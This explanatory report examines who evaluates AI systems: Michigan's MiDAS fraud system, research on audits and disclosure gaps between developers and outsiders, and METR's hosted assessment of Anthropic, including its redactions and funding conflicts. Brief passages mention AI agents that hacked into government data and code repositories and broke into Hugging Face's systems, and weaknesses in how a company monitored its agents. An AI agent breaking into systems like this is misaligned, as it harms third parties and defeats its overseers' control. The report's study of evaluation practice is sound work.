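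Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, whose reliance on its software supplier hindered later audits, is a stronger example of why use matters. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS compared claims with employers' filings and federal databases. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account.

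If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, MiDAS automatically issued a finding of fraud. It imposed penalties of up to four times the benefits received and began to seize wages and tax refunds, without a prior hearing. Until August 2015, no human took part in these decisions. Gilman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, writes that MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people over two years. The state's Auditor General later reviewed over 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. In 2024, a class action ended in a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 claimants.

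Much of the harm came from how the agency used the MiDAS software. A test of the matching program might have shown that it compared records correctly, but neither a discrepancy between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire amounts to fraud. An evaluator would have had to follow cases from the first flag to the seized wages and check a sample by hand to find the fault. An evaluation scheme limited to frontier developers would not have covered MiDAS.

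The case also suggests that deployers may not always be best placed to evaluate a system in use, because they may need their supplier's help to read the downstream information they nominally hold. In its response to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed an ageing system and "vendor dependence" for its difficulty in making changes. In *audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the agency promoted a new $78 million system partly because it gave the agency easier access to its own data.

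*Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an example of the kind of evaluation Kalkar and colleagues want. It independently audits a working public employment system, using five years of real decisions to look for disparities between groups at different stages of recruitment and over time. The paper describes such audits as rare. Earlier research on Germany's public employment service, for instance, used real administrative data but evaluated models that were never in use.

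The main reply is that some of the most severe risks arise before or outside any one deployment. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs only one account, and studying how employers use the model would not reveal whether it could help. If a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no deployer to examine. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest testing even some closed models as if their weights were public, because the weights could leak. Kalkar and colleagues themselves begin with recent cases in which AI agents hacked into government data and outside code repositories. The victims had not deployed those agents, so evaluating the victims' own use of AI would not have protected them.

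Waiting for evidence from use can also be dangerous. Buck expects the current risks from frontier AI to look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. Weidinger and colleagues describe the general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. Evaluating a technology early gives more opportunity to change it, but less is known then about its effects.

The best guide to which kind of evaluation should come first seems to be whether the harm can be undone. An employer that discovers a biased cut-off can change it and reconsider some of the people it rejected, although many will have suffered in the meantime, whereas a developer cannot recall published weights. Kalkar and colleagues could accept much of this argument, since their criteria for requiring outside verification include the severity and reversibility of harm. The remaining disagreement is mostly about resources. They describe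 the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the frontier companies, so work on one kind of risk will probably take people away from the other.

### Who takes part in audits of integrated systems

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed audits that look beyond the model to how an AI system's parts work together, how the system fits its surroundings, or how several AI systems interact. As a warning, they cite the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration, including an inadequately reviewed software update and pilots who had not been trained to handle the resulting errors.

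They searched six academic databases in November 2024 and added papers they already had, which gave them 4,259 documents to screen. Two reviewers voted on each title and abstract, and all three discussed any disagreement. They kept 58 documents and recorded who had a significant role in each audit.

| Role | Share of documents | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 47% | Examining data, models and the connections between them |
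| People called "auditors" | 45% | Often unspecified |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | 45% | Setting expectations and interpreting results |
| End users | 40% | Reporting faults they encounter |
| Outside vendors | 26% | Supplying records, without leading the audit |
| Policymakers | 17% | Procurement and governance, mainly where several AI systems interact |
| Managers | 10% | The same |

These figures partly support the idea of matching evaluators to questions. Developers mostly examined the connections between a system's parts, while domain experts and users mostly examined how the system worked in its surroundings. But about two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, so the shares reflect whom researchers want to involve more than who takes part in practice. Davis and colleagues also found that access strongly influenced the choice of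 roles. Developers may appear so often because they have access to the system, which does not make them the best people to judge it.

In 66% of the documents, several roles shared the work. In one audit method for medical scans, a radiologist and a data scientist together read every case in which the AI had failed. Neither could have done this well alone, because the radiologist can recognise a dangerous mistake and the data scientist may be able to explain it. But Davis and colleagues warn that shared audits often leave it unclear who is responsible for the result. Nearly three-quarters of the documents took an internal approach, so many of the people checking a system were also responsible for it.

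Even in this selection, model developers rarely worked with the firms that built products with their models, so audits tended to examine either the model or its use. Some authors said they had audited a system when they had measured only the model's accuracy. Davis and colleagues probably missed work by companies and community groups, because they searched academic sources and included only documents in English.

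### Users and affected people as evaluators

The 40% figure for end users is surprisingly high, but Davis and colleagues use the word "audit" broadly when they describe these users as leading audits. Their examples include tools that help a person double-check an AI system's output and systems that let communities investigate harmful behaviour on a large scale. A recruiter who corrects one misread résumé has checked an output but has not shown how often the product makes the mistake.

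The people a system affects are often not its users. In the hiring example, the users are recruiters, who can see the scores and may notice that the product undervalues foreign degrees. The applicants it affects see much less, but they sometimes know things that nobody else does. In Michigan, a claimant who had never received a questionnaire, or who had an innocent explanation for a discrepancy, knew immediately that the finding of fraud was wrong, while an evaluator with full access to the software would still have had to ask the claimant.

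One complaint is weak evidence about a system, because every system makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues (2025) use the term "aggregated individual reporting" for collecting many people's reports about a particular system and looking for patterns. The reports can reveal problems that a planned evaluation would miss, because nobody has to decide in advance which failure to test for.

The number of reports is hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the employer, 3,000 of them over 40, and 200 applicants report a rejection they believe was unfair. If 120 of those reports come from applicants over 40, then 4% of the older applicants (120/3,000) filed a report, compared with about 1.1% of the younger ones (80/7,000). The older applicants' reporting rate is 3.5 times as high.

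That could mean that the product treats older applicants worse, or that they are more likely to complain. If older people are twice as likely to report the same treatment, the remaining ratio is 3.5/2 = 1.75. If they are 3.5 times as likely, the difference in reporting explains the whole ratio. An evaluator can therefore work out how large that difference would have to be to explain the whole pattern, and judge whether it is plausible. The evaluator also needs to know how many people of each age applied, which only the employer or the vendor can say. Reports are probably most useful for deciding where to look. A regulator or researcher can then ask for the records.

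Collecting reports also burdens the people who make them. Weidinger and colleagues note that taking part in evaluations takes time, and that recording sensitive traits can put communities at risk. An applicant may reasonably hesitate to disclose a disability or ethnic origin to another database, but without such details an evaluator cannot compare groups.

Affected people can also help decide what an evaluation should measure. *Beyond Bias Detection* notes that little is known about how non-experts audit AI in practice. It describes a study of how non-experts auditing public-sector AI identify harms, decide which groups need attention first and handle trade-offs over fairness. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal for accessibility testing in which people with disabilities join the teams that try to make a system fail, and testing takes place in the homes, workplaces and public spaces where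 people use the system. In the hiring example, such a team might include an applicant with a gap in employment because of illness, who could ask how the product scores that gap before the employer has rejected anyone because of it.

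## What developers and outsiders report

All four ways of classifying evaluators assume that it matters who does the evaluating. It could matter because an outsider might find problems that a developer misses, or publish results that a developer would keep private. Most of the evidence is about publication, because researchers can count what each side discloses.

The largest comparison of what developers and outsiders report is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025, revised for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026). They collected what developers published with 186 releases of general-purpose models, plus 248 later sources whose results came mostly from outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost,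 and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content.

Sixteen volunteers scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation of the topic and 1 if it mentioned one vaguely, as in "We check for X". It scored 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. For the two cost topics, a report could also score 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of chip, that let a reader estimate the cost. When two volunteers scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

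Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The developers' average covers both their release reports, which averaged only about 0.56, and the results they published later, which averaged roughly 2. By type of developer, release reports averaged 0.36 for government-affiliated bodies, 0.56 for both companies and non-profits, and 0.77 for academic groups (the match with the overall developer average is a coincidence). Among individual developers, Google had the highest average at release, at 1.30, while xAI scored 0 on every topic for all three of its models.

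Reuel and colleagues then used a regression to compare developers' scores with outsiders' on each topic, controlling for the year, whether the model's weights were public, and the developer's type, country and region. A developer's estimated odds of reaching a given score ranged from about a ninth of an outsider's for financial cost (coefficient -2.22) to about a hundredth for unequal performance (-4.66). If an outsider had a 90% chance of scoring at least 2, for example, a comparable developer would have a 49% chance on financial cost and an 8% chance on unequal performance.

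| Topic | Share of release reports that cover it | Average score of those that do | Number of outsiders' results | Regression coefficient for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 2.1 | 465 | -3.64 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 | -3.93 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 2.0 | 386 | -4.66 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 1.6 | 154 | -2.92 |
| Privacy | 17% | 1.6 | 162 | -4.55 |
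| Financial cost | 46% | 1.2 | 164 | -2.22 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 1.5 | 0 | No basis for comparison |

The third column is calculated from the published averages and counts. Reuel and colleagues write that the gap holds for all seven topics, but their regression tables show it for only six. They found no outside evaluations of the seventh, data and moderation labour, so they had nothing to compare with the developers' reports.

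### What only developers can report

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mention data and moderation labour. Outsiders cannot easily supply this information. They can test a model for bias by sending it prompts, but they cannot tell from its answers how many people labelled the training data or what those people earned. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on this labour, on where the training data came from, on financial costs and on the infrastructure used for training.

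Outsiders can measure some of a model's environmental impact if its weights are public. They can run the model and measure the electricity it uses, but the electricity used in training is much harder to establish without the developer's records. Reuel and colleagues found 18 outside results on the environmental impact of Google's models, some of which have public weights, and none for Anthropic's, which are all closed. They also found none for DeepSeek's models, which have public weights, so access doesn't fully explain the difference.

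Developers have been reporting less about the environmental impact of their models. Weighted by the number of models, the quarterly scores in the first version of the study average about 1.6 for models released in 2022, 0.6 for 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 for the first three quarters of 2025. Scores for reporting on bias fell less, from about 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025. They rose to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, but that quarter had only 11 releases.

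Such averages could fall only because less open companies started releasing models, so following one developer over time helps. Meta scored 3 on bias for each of its releases up to Llama 2 in July 2023, then 0 or 1 for its next four releases. But it still scored 3 on environmental impact for Llama 4 in April 2025, so not every developer's environmental reporting declined.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the reasons. One, who worked on model design at a company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another company employee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Several interviewees said that sensitive content gets more attention, partly because companies understand how a toxic answer could damage their reputation. A university researcher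 gave a more innocent explanation, saying that some biases depend so much on context that no tests for them exist.

These interviews are good evidence that some developers stay quiet on purpose, but they do not show how common this is. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and three of the ten worked at universities or a civil society group, not for developers. The interview guide also had interviewers show people charts of the trends before asking about the causes, so the answers explain a decline the interviewees had just seen and do not independently confirm it.

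### What the gap measures

The two averages are calculated differently when an evaluator publishes nothing on a topic, so the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 does not show how much an evaluator's identity matters. A developer that publishes nothing about privacy scores 0 for it, while an outsider who does the same is left out of the privacy data. Release reports that cover a topic average about 1.7, more than halfway from 0.56 to 2.64.

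The order reverses for financial cost, where the average is about 1.2 for developers who report something and about 1.0 for outsiders. The comparison is loose because Reuel and colleagues counted outsiders' estimates of what it costs to complete a task with a model but excluded developers' price lists.

Giving a score of 0 when a developer reports nothing is still reasonable if the question is what developers disclose. An unpublished privacy test doesn't help a vendor choose a model for its screening product. But the regression includes these zeros, so its coefficients combine the effect of publishing nothing with the effect of publishing too little detail.

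The two sides also publish in different kinds of document. Reuel and colleagues searched for outsiders' papers from 2024 onwards and kept only peer-reviewed ones, except for some that team members suggested. They also included public leaderboards. Peer reviewers usually expect authors to explain their methods, so this filter favours papers that would score 3. The developers' material included blog posts and press releases, which had not been through peer review.

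The type of document seems to explain part of the gap, because later work by developers' own staff averages roughly 2, much closer to the outsiders' score. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report but published fairness results for it about 18 months later. Later work is also a selected sample, since it exists only where a developer had something to publish, and it may come after customers have chosen a model.

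The outsiders' average also leaves out most of the evaluators with the deepest access. Reuel and colleagues excluded most joint evaluations by developers and organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, because these mainly cover other topics, such as biological weapons. The public often learns about this work from a developer's system card, a document published with a new model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. A thorough outside test can therefore look vague in the developer's summary.

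The scores measure how much evaluators disclose, so an unsound evaluation can score high. A university group that published every detail of a badly designed bias test would score 3, while a vendor that ran an excellent test and published only the result would score 2. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that nobody can judge an evaluation's quality until the evaluator discloses enough about it. That is a good reason to measure disclosure first, but the study cannot show whether outsiders' findings are more accurate than developers'.

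Finally, the study covers general-purpose models before anyone builds them into a product, so it does not cover a screening vendor's prompts or an employer's cut-off score. The public record on systems in use also has large gaps. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that tracks how companies share information, finds that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

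### Comparing evaluators on the same test

To isolate the effect of an evaluator's identity, researchers would have to give a developer's team and an outside team the same version of a model, the same test, and equal access, money and time. Both teams would register their plans in advance, so that any missing result would count as withheld. Other people would score the reports with the teams' names removed. A difference in the measurements would suggest that identity affects what evaluators find, and a difference in what the teams published would suggest that it affects what they disclose. Because any two teams may differ in skill, the experiment would need many teams, ideally with tests assigned at random.

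Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. The closest substitute is a comparison in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a database of about 100,000 published results. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The researchers checked whether each record included basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. On average, developers' records contained 0.0% of these settings and outsiders' records contained 16.6%.

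Differences in topic cannot explain this gap, so it is better evidence than the averages in the earlier study. But the way the database was compiled might explain some of it. Some records come directly from the logs of common testing software, which can capture settings automatically, and outsiders' results may have come from these logs more often. The two studies also share several lead authors, although they use different data. Even the outsiders' records lacked about five-sixths of the settings.

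*Evaluation Cards* reports that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. This does not show that developers inflate their scores, because the count does not indicate whose scores were higher and the threshold does not account for chance.

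Differences in testing software alone can change a model's score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same test of general knowledge because the test was run with different software. Anyone who knew only that two different organisations had produced the scores might have suspected one of them of bias.

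When developers disclose little about how they ran a test, it is hard to tell whether they chose a method to flatter their model or simply used a different one. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but says the exact cause is difficult to determine, because organisations often do not report the prompt and settings they used.

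Developers' comparisons with their rivals have the same problem. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with public weights. In 22 of them, developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, so the tests may have differed. Only eight reports described rerunning the rival models under one setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

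### What auditors say about their access

Researchers can also study the effect of identity by asking evaluators what they could see and publish. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations who carried out algorithmic audits or did closely related work. They interviewed leaders in the field and received 152 replies to an anonymous survey, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. They use "second party" for contractors and "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the company they audit.

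None of the first-party auditors said they lacked necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. The whole survey included only 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so one or two different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably. Most respondents were in the United States. As one would expect, insiders reported fewer access problems than outsiders, but the survey cannot establish how large the difference is.

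Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results. First- and second-party auditors more often said they could not disclose theirs, and several respondents blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and only four linked to any results. A journalist who collected data from websites said the biggest barrier to that work was probably legal, because a US computer crime law might apply to anyone who broke a site's terms of service.

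In the survey, first-party and third-party auditors gave similar answers about whether bias audits should focus on unequal outcomes and treat a system's code and methodology as unimportant. Only 33% of first-party and 38% of third-party auditors disagreed, compared with 74% of all respondents. Both groups were small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that they may differ more in what they can see and publish than in how they think an audit should work.

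Companies did not always fix the problems that auditors found. In the same survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% said companies would not commit to addressing the problems an audit uncovered.

No comparable survey of auditors seems to have appeared since, so it is unclear how much these shares have changed. Some access problems have lasted. People interviewed for Staufer, Yang and colleagues' *Audit Cards* (2025) said that developers could still choose whether to give outside auditors access to their closed models.

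The closest thing to a newer survey is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which examines published documents rather than asking auditors about their experience. It traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. A few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

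## Can an evaluator hired or hosted by the developer be independent?

An evaluator that works in a developer's offices or takes its money can often learn more than one that does neither, but it also has more reason to please the developer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* calls this a tension between access and independence, and illustrates it with self-driving cars. US crash reports do not include the miles each company's cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, has the mileage records for its cars, so an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver could compare Waymo's crash rate with an estimate for human drivers. However, Waymo was involved in the analysis and had an interest in the result.

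The paper treats such work as legitimate, since often only the operator can do it. It recommends that operators disclose how they defined and compared the data, and that others independently replicate the work where feasible. Independent replication is harder to arrange for an AI developer, because someone has to go into the company and examine training records and internal logs that are full of trade secrets.

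Supporters of hosted evaluation mostly focus on how much an evaluator can find, while critics focus on how much it will publish. Suppose a system has ten serious problems. An evaluator inside the developer might find eight and publish five, while an outsider might find and publish three. The public would learn more from the insider, and the developer could fix all eight. But if the insider published only two, the public would learn more from the outsider, and the insider's report might mislead people by sounding thorough.

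### What an evaluator gains by working inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the fullest case for having evaluators work closely with the developer. It proposes giving outside evaluators the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Evaluators could then check one source against another. For instance, they might read in a policy that somebody reviews every safety alert, then hear staff admit that they have no time to do so.

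Evaluators on site can also ask for more when the first answer is inadequate. METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI when they investigated the agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the records it gave them, and requested a fuller set. OpenAI agreed to two extra visits, which lengthened the investigation from two days to six. In an earlier trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents.

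The paper recommends that the developer and the evaluators agree before the work starts on what the evaluators can see, how they handle secrets, what they may publish, and how they are protected from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request for information.

Three further terms would protect the evaluators' independence, and each has a precedent in finance or nuclear power:

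- Rotation: different people do successive reviews, so that evaluators do not grow too close to the staff. The drawback is that each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems.
- Cooling-off periods: evaluators wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Senior US bank examiners can't accept pay from a bank they examined for one year, and senior auditors face a similar limit on top financial jobs at a client. Such rules make evaluators harder to recruit.
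- Disclosure of conflicts: evaluators declare financial, professional and personal ties. US audit firms must do this in writing before they accept a client and every year afterwards.

The paper does not propose excluding everyone who has ever had ties to a frontier developer, because too few experts would remain. At a minimum, it proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and never accept payment that depends on the result.

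It also recommends that evaluators be present continuously rather than visit occasionally. Developers change their systems constantly, and a developer that chooses the date of a visit can invite evaluators when it expects favorable results. The paper accepts that working closely with a developer for a long time could weaken evaluators' independence, and suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings.

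The proposal's precedents for a continuous presence are US government inspectors. Federal inspectors must be present while a meat plant slaughters animals, at least two work at each nuclear power plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. These precedents are good evidence that an inspector can be useful on site for years. But the inspected companies did not choose their inspectors and cannot remove them, whereas a developer that invites an evaluator can decline to renew the invitation.

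### The developers' promises

In their safety policies, developers have long left outside evaluation to their own discretion. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible".

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams. Amodei described them as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

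Anthropic also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as spinning out a full-service evaluation practice. They call Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague, and warn that disagreements over publication, which Reuters reported in October, already threaten the evaluators' independence.

Amodei has proposed letting a developer redact material from a report if it is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not if it merely looks bad. The distinction is useful, though "commercially sensitive" could cover much of what an evaluator sees inside an AI company.

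Some developers may want the right to stop publication altogether. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses such an exit clause as a way to attract reluctant developers, but treats a guarantee against blocked findings as a priority. Blocking reports could mislead the public. For example, if evaluators write five favourable and five critical reports, and developers block four of the critical ones, the public sees five favourable reports and one critical one. Developers would at least have to disclose that each review took place, so people could count the missing reports.

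### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work on AI research at Anthropic shows what a hosted evaluator can reveal and what its host can withhold. The work began in August, before Amodei's commitment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent just over eleven weeks on it, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

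METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

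METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI.

METR's access clearly gave the public new information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

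METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with the company on an important point. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outside reader can check whether METR's conclusion follows from its published estimates, see how much the answer changes under different assumptions, and compare the trend with Epoch AI's public index, on which Anthropic based its own. METR could describe the evidence Anthropic redacted only by general type, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

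According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The redactions are therefore more serious than they would be if the evidence were clear, because readers have to rely on METR's summary of evidence that another expert might interpret differently.

Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts, that the material could accelerate other developers, is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere could add to the risks METR was studying. It also matches Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Amodei's narrower redaction rule would probably have allowed many of the same cuts.

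The terms evidently also let Anthropic remove part of the assessment after it had started. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result.

Some hosted evaluations leave the public less dependent on the evaluator's word. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The difference may be due to the subject, since the best evidence of how fast a company is improving its models is also what its rivals would most like to have.

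News coverage can easily leave out these details. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the result to "an independent monitoring group". Readers can't tell from that phrase that there were redactions.

### Money, jobs and friends

Kalkar and colleagues' main example of compromised evaluation is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. If one agency wouldn't give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. They gave AAA ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

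The comparison fits a vendor that pays for an audit of its résumé-screening product and wants a certificate to show customers. It fits METR less well, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and did not issue a grade that Anthropic needed to sell anything. Developers will be more tempted to shop for a lenient evaluator as laws and large customers start to require a passing result.

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer. METR used free access to Anthropic's models in the assessment, mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. METR has used this access and these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If it fell out with these companies, it might have to pay for that use or do without it.

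The prospect of a job with the developer can also create a conflict of interest. The METR employee who had discussed a role with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. The review was a sensible precaution, but a cooling-off rule would have been stronger, because it would have prevented the employee from taking the job straight away.

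Shared social circles are harder to regulate. Bogen and two co-authors, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier company staff, who often hold similar views about which risks matter. Bak-Coleman makes a similar criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR.

These ties don't necessarily make an evaluator lenient. People who worry about the same catastrophic risks as a developer's safety staff might be inclined to find acceleration alarming, or to overlook everyday harms such as unfair hiring. METR's main result agreed with what Amodei had been saying in public, and a report that a company's products are improving quickly may not hurt its sales. The November assessment is therefore a fairly weak test of whether METR would publish something Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

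An earlier review is better evidence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

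METR published both its original review and a version updated to reflect Anthropic's expected corrections, with an explanation of the differences. Anyone can compare the two and see whether METR softened its criticism after talking to the company. Other hosted evaluators could do the same with little extra work.

Three months after that review, Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the new assessment, so the criticism did not end the relationship. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, and it agreed again in November. Nobody yet knows what would happen if a hosted evaluator announced that a profitable model was too dangerous to release. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

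### Separating the fee from the choice of evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues think companies should pay for outside evaluation but not choose who does it. They propose a compulsory fund, with fees that depend on the amount and complexity of the work. Approved evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A separate fund administrator would check their expertise and security before comparing prices, and would divide the work if several were qualified. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

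The administrator would pay evaluators for completed stages of the work, whatever they found. It would pay no bonus for a favourable result. It would also pay none for finding more faults, because that would create the opposite bias.

Several existing institutions separate payment from control to some extent, but none of them is quite what Kalkar and colleagues propose.

| Institution | Who pays | What the payer does not control | Limit as a precedent |
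|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | The PCAOB's inspections of auditors' work | The fees pay for oversight, not for the audits themselves |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's "skilled person" reviews | The regulated firm | Whether a review takes place | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
| US Food and Drug Administration | Drug companies, through fees | The agency's decision on a drug | The companies supply the trial results |
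| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Dismissal of board members, which needs the trustees' consent | The board relies on Meta to top up the trust |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | The evaluation of research projects | It needs some public money |

Financial audit supports the proposal less than it first appears, because American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The reforms that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s kept that arrangement but added controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and the PCAOB now inspects samples of their work. A cautious lawmaker could take this as a reason to start with the same controls for AI. Kalkar and colleagues want those controls too, including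 a ban on selling advice to a company under evaluation. The ban would matter most for consulting firms, which might otherwise evaluate a company gently in the hope of winning larger contracts.

The British reviews are a closer precedent for assignment, because the regulator can choose the reviewer and make the firm pay. Meta's Oversight Board shows the risk of voluntary funding. Meta cannot take back the money in the trust, but the board's members know it will run out.

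In the hiring example, a fund would remove the audit firm's fear of losing the vendor as a client. The firm would want to please the fund's administrator instead, which helps only if the administrator rewards careful work. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have a separate organization check a sample of evaluations and use the results to help decide who gets future work.

A fund's administrator, choosing from a small pool, might still send a frontier developer the same evaluators it would have invited itself, with the same friends and opinions. Kalkar and colleagues say more research is needed on how to manage political and ideological conflicts. Most of the institutions needed do not exist yet, and companies could capture them too. All four writers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so organisations like theirs might benefit from the fund.

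Assignment alone also does not give an evaluator access. An evaluator assigned by a public body would still need the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that Anthropic gave METR, and a developer may be less open with an evaluator it did not choose. The two proposals work best together, with a public body choosing the evaluators and the law requiring the developer to give them access. A regulator could then receive confidential evidence in full, even if the public received only a summary.

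This would take time to set up. Until then, a hosted evaluator with published terms and the right to report every redaction seems better than no inside evaluation, as long as nobody treats its report as a substitute for work by evaluators the developer did not invite.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The quickest check would be for a second qualified evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, to review the redacted evidence and state publicly whether METR's report described it fairly. Anthropic would not have to reveal anything to its competitors. One such review could not show that hosted evaluators are generally reliable, but a serious disagreement would be a strong reason for doubt.

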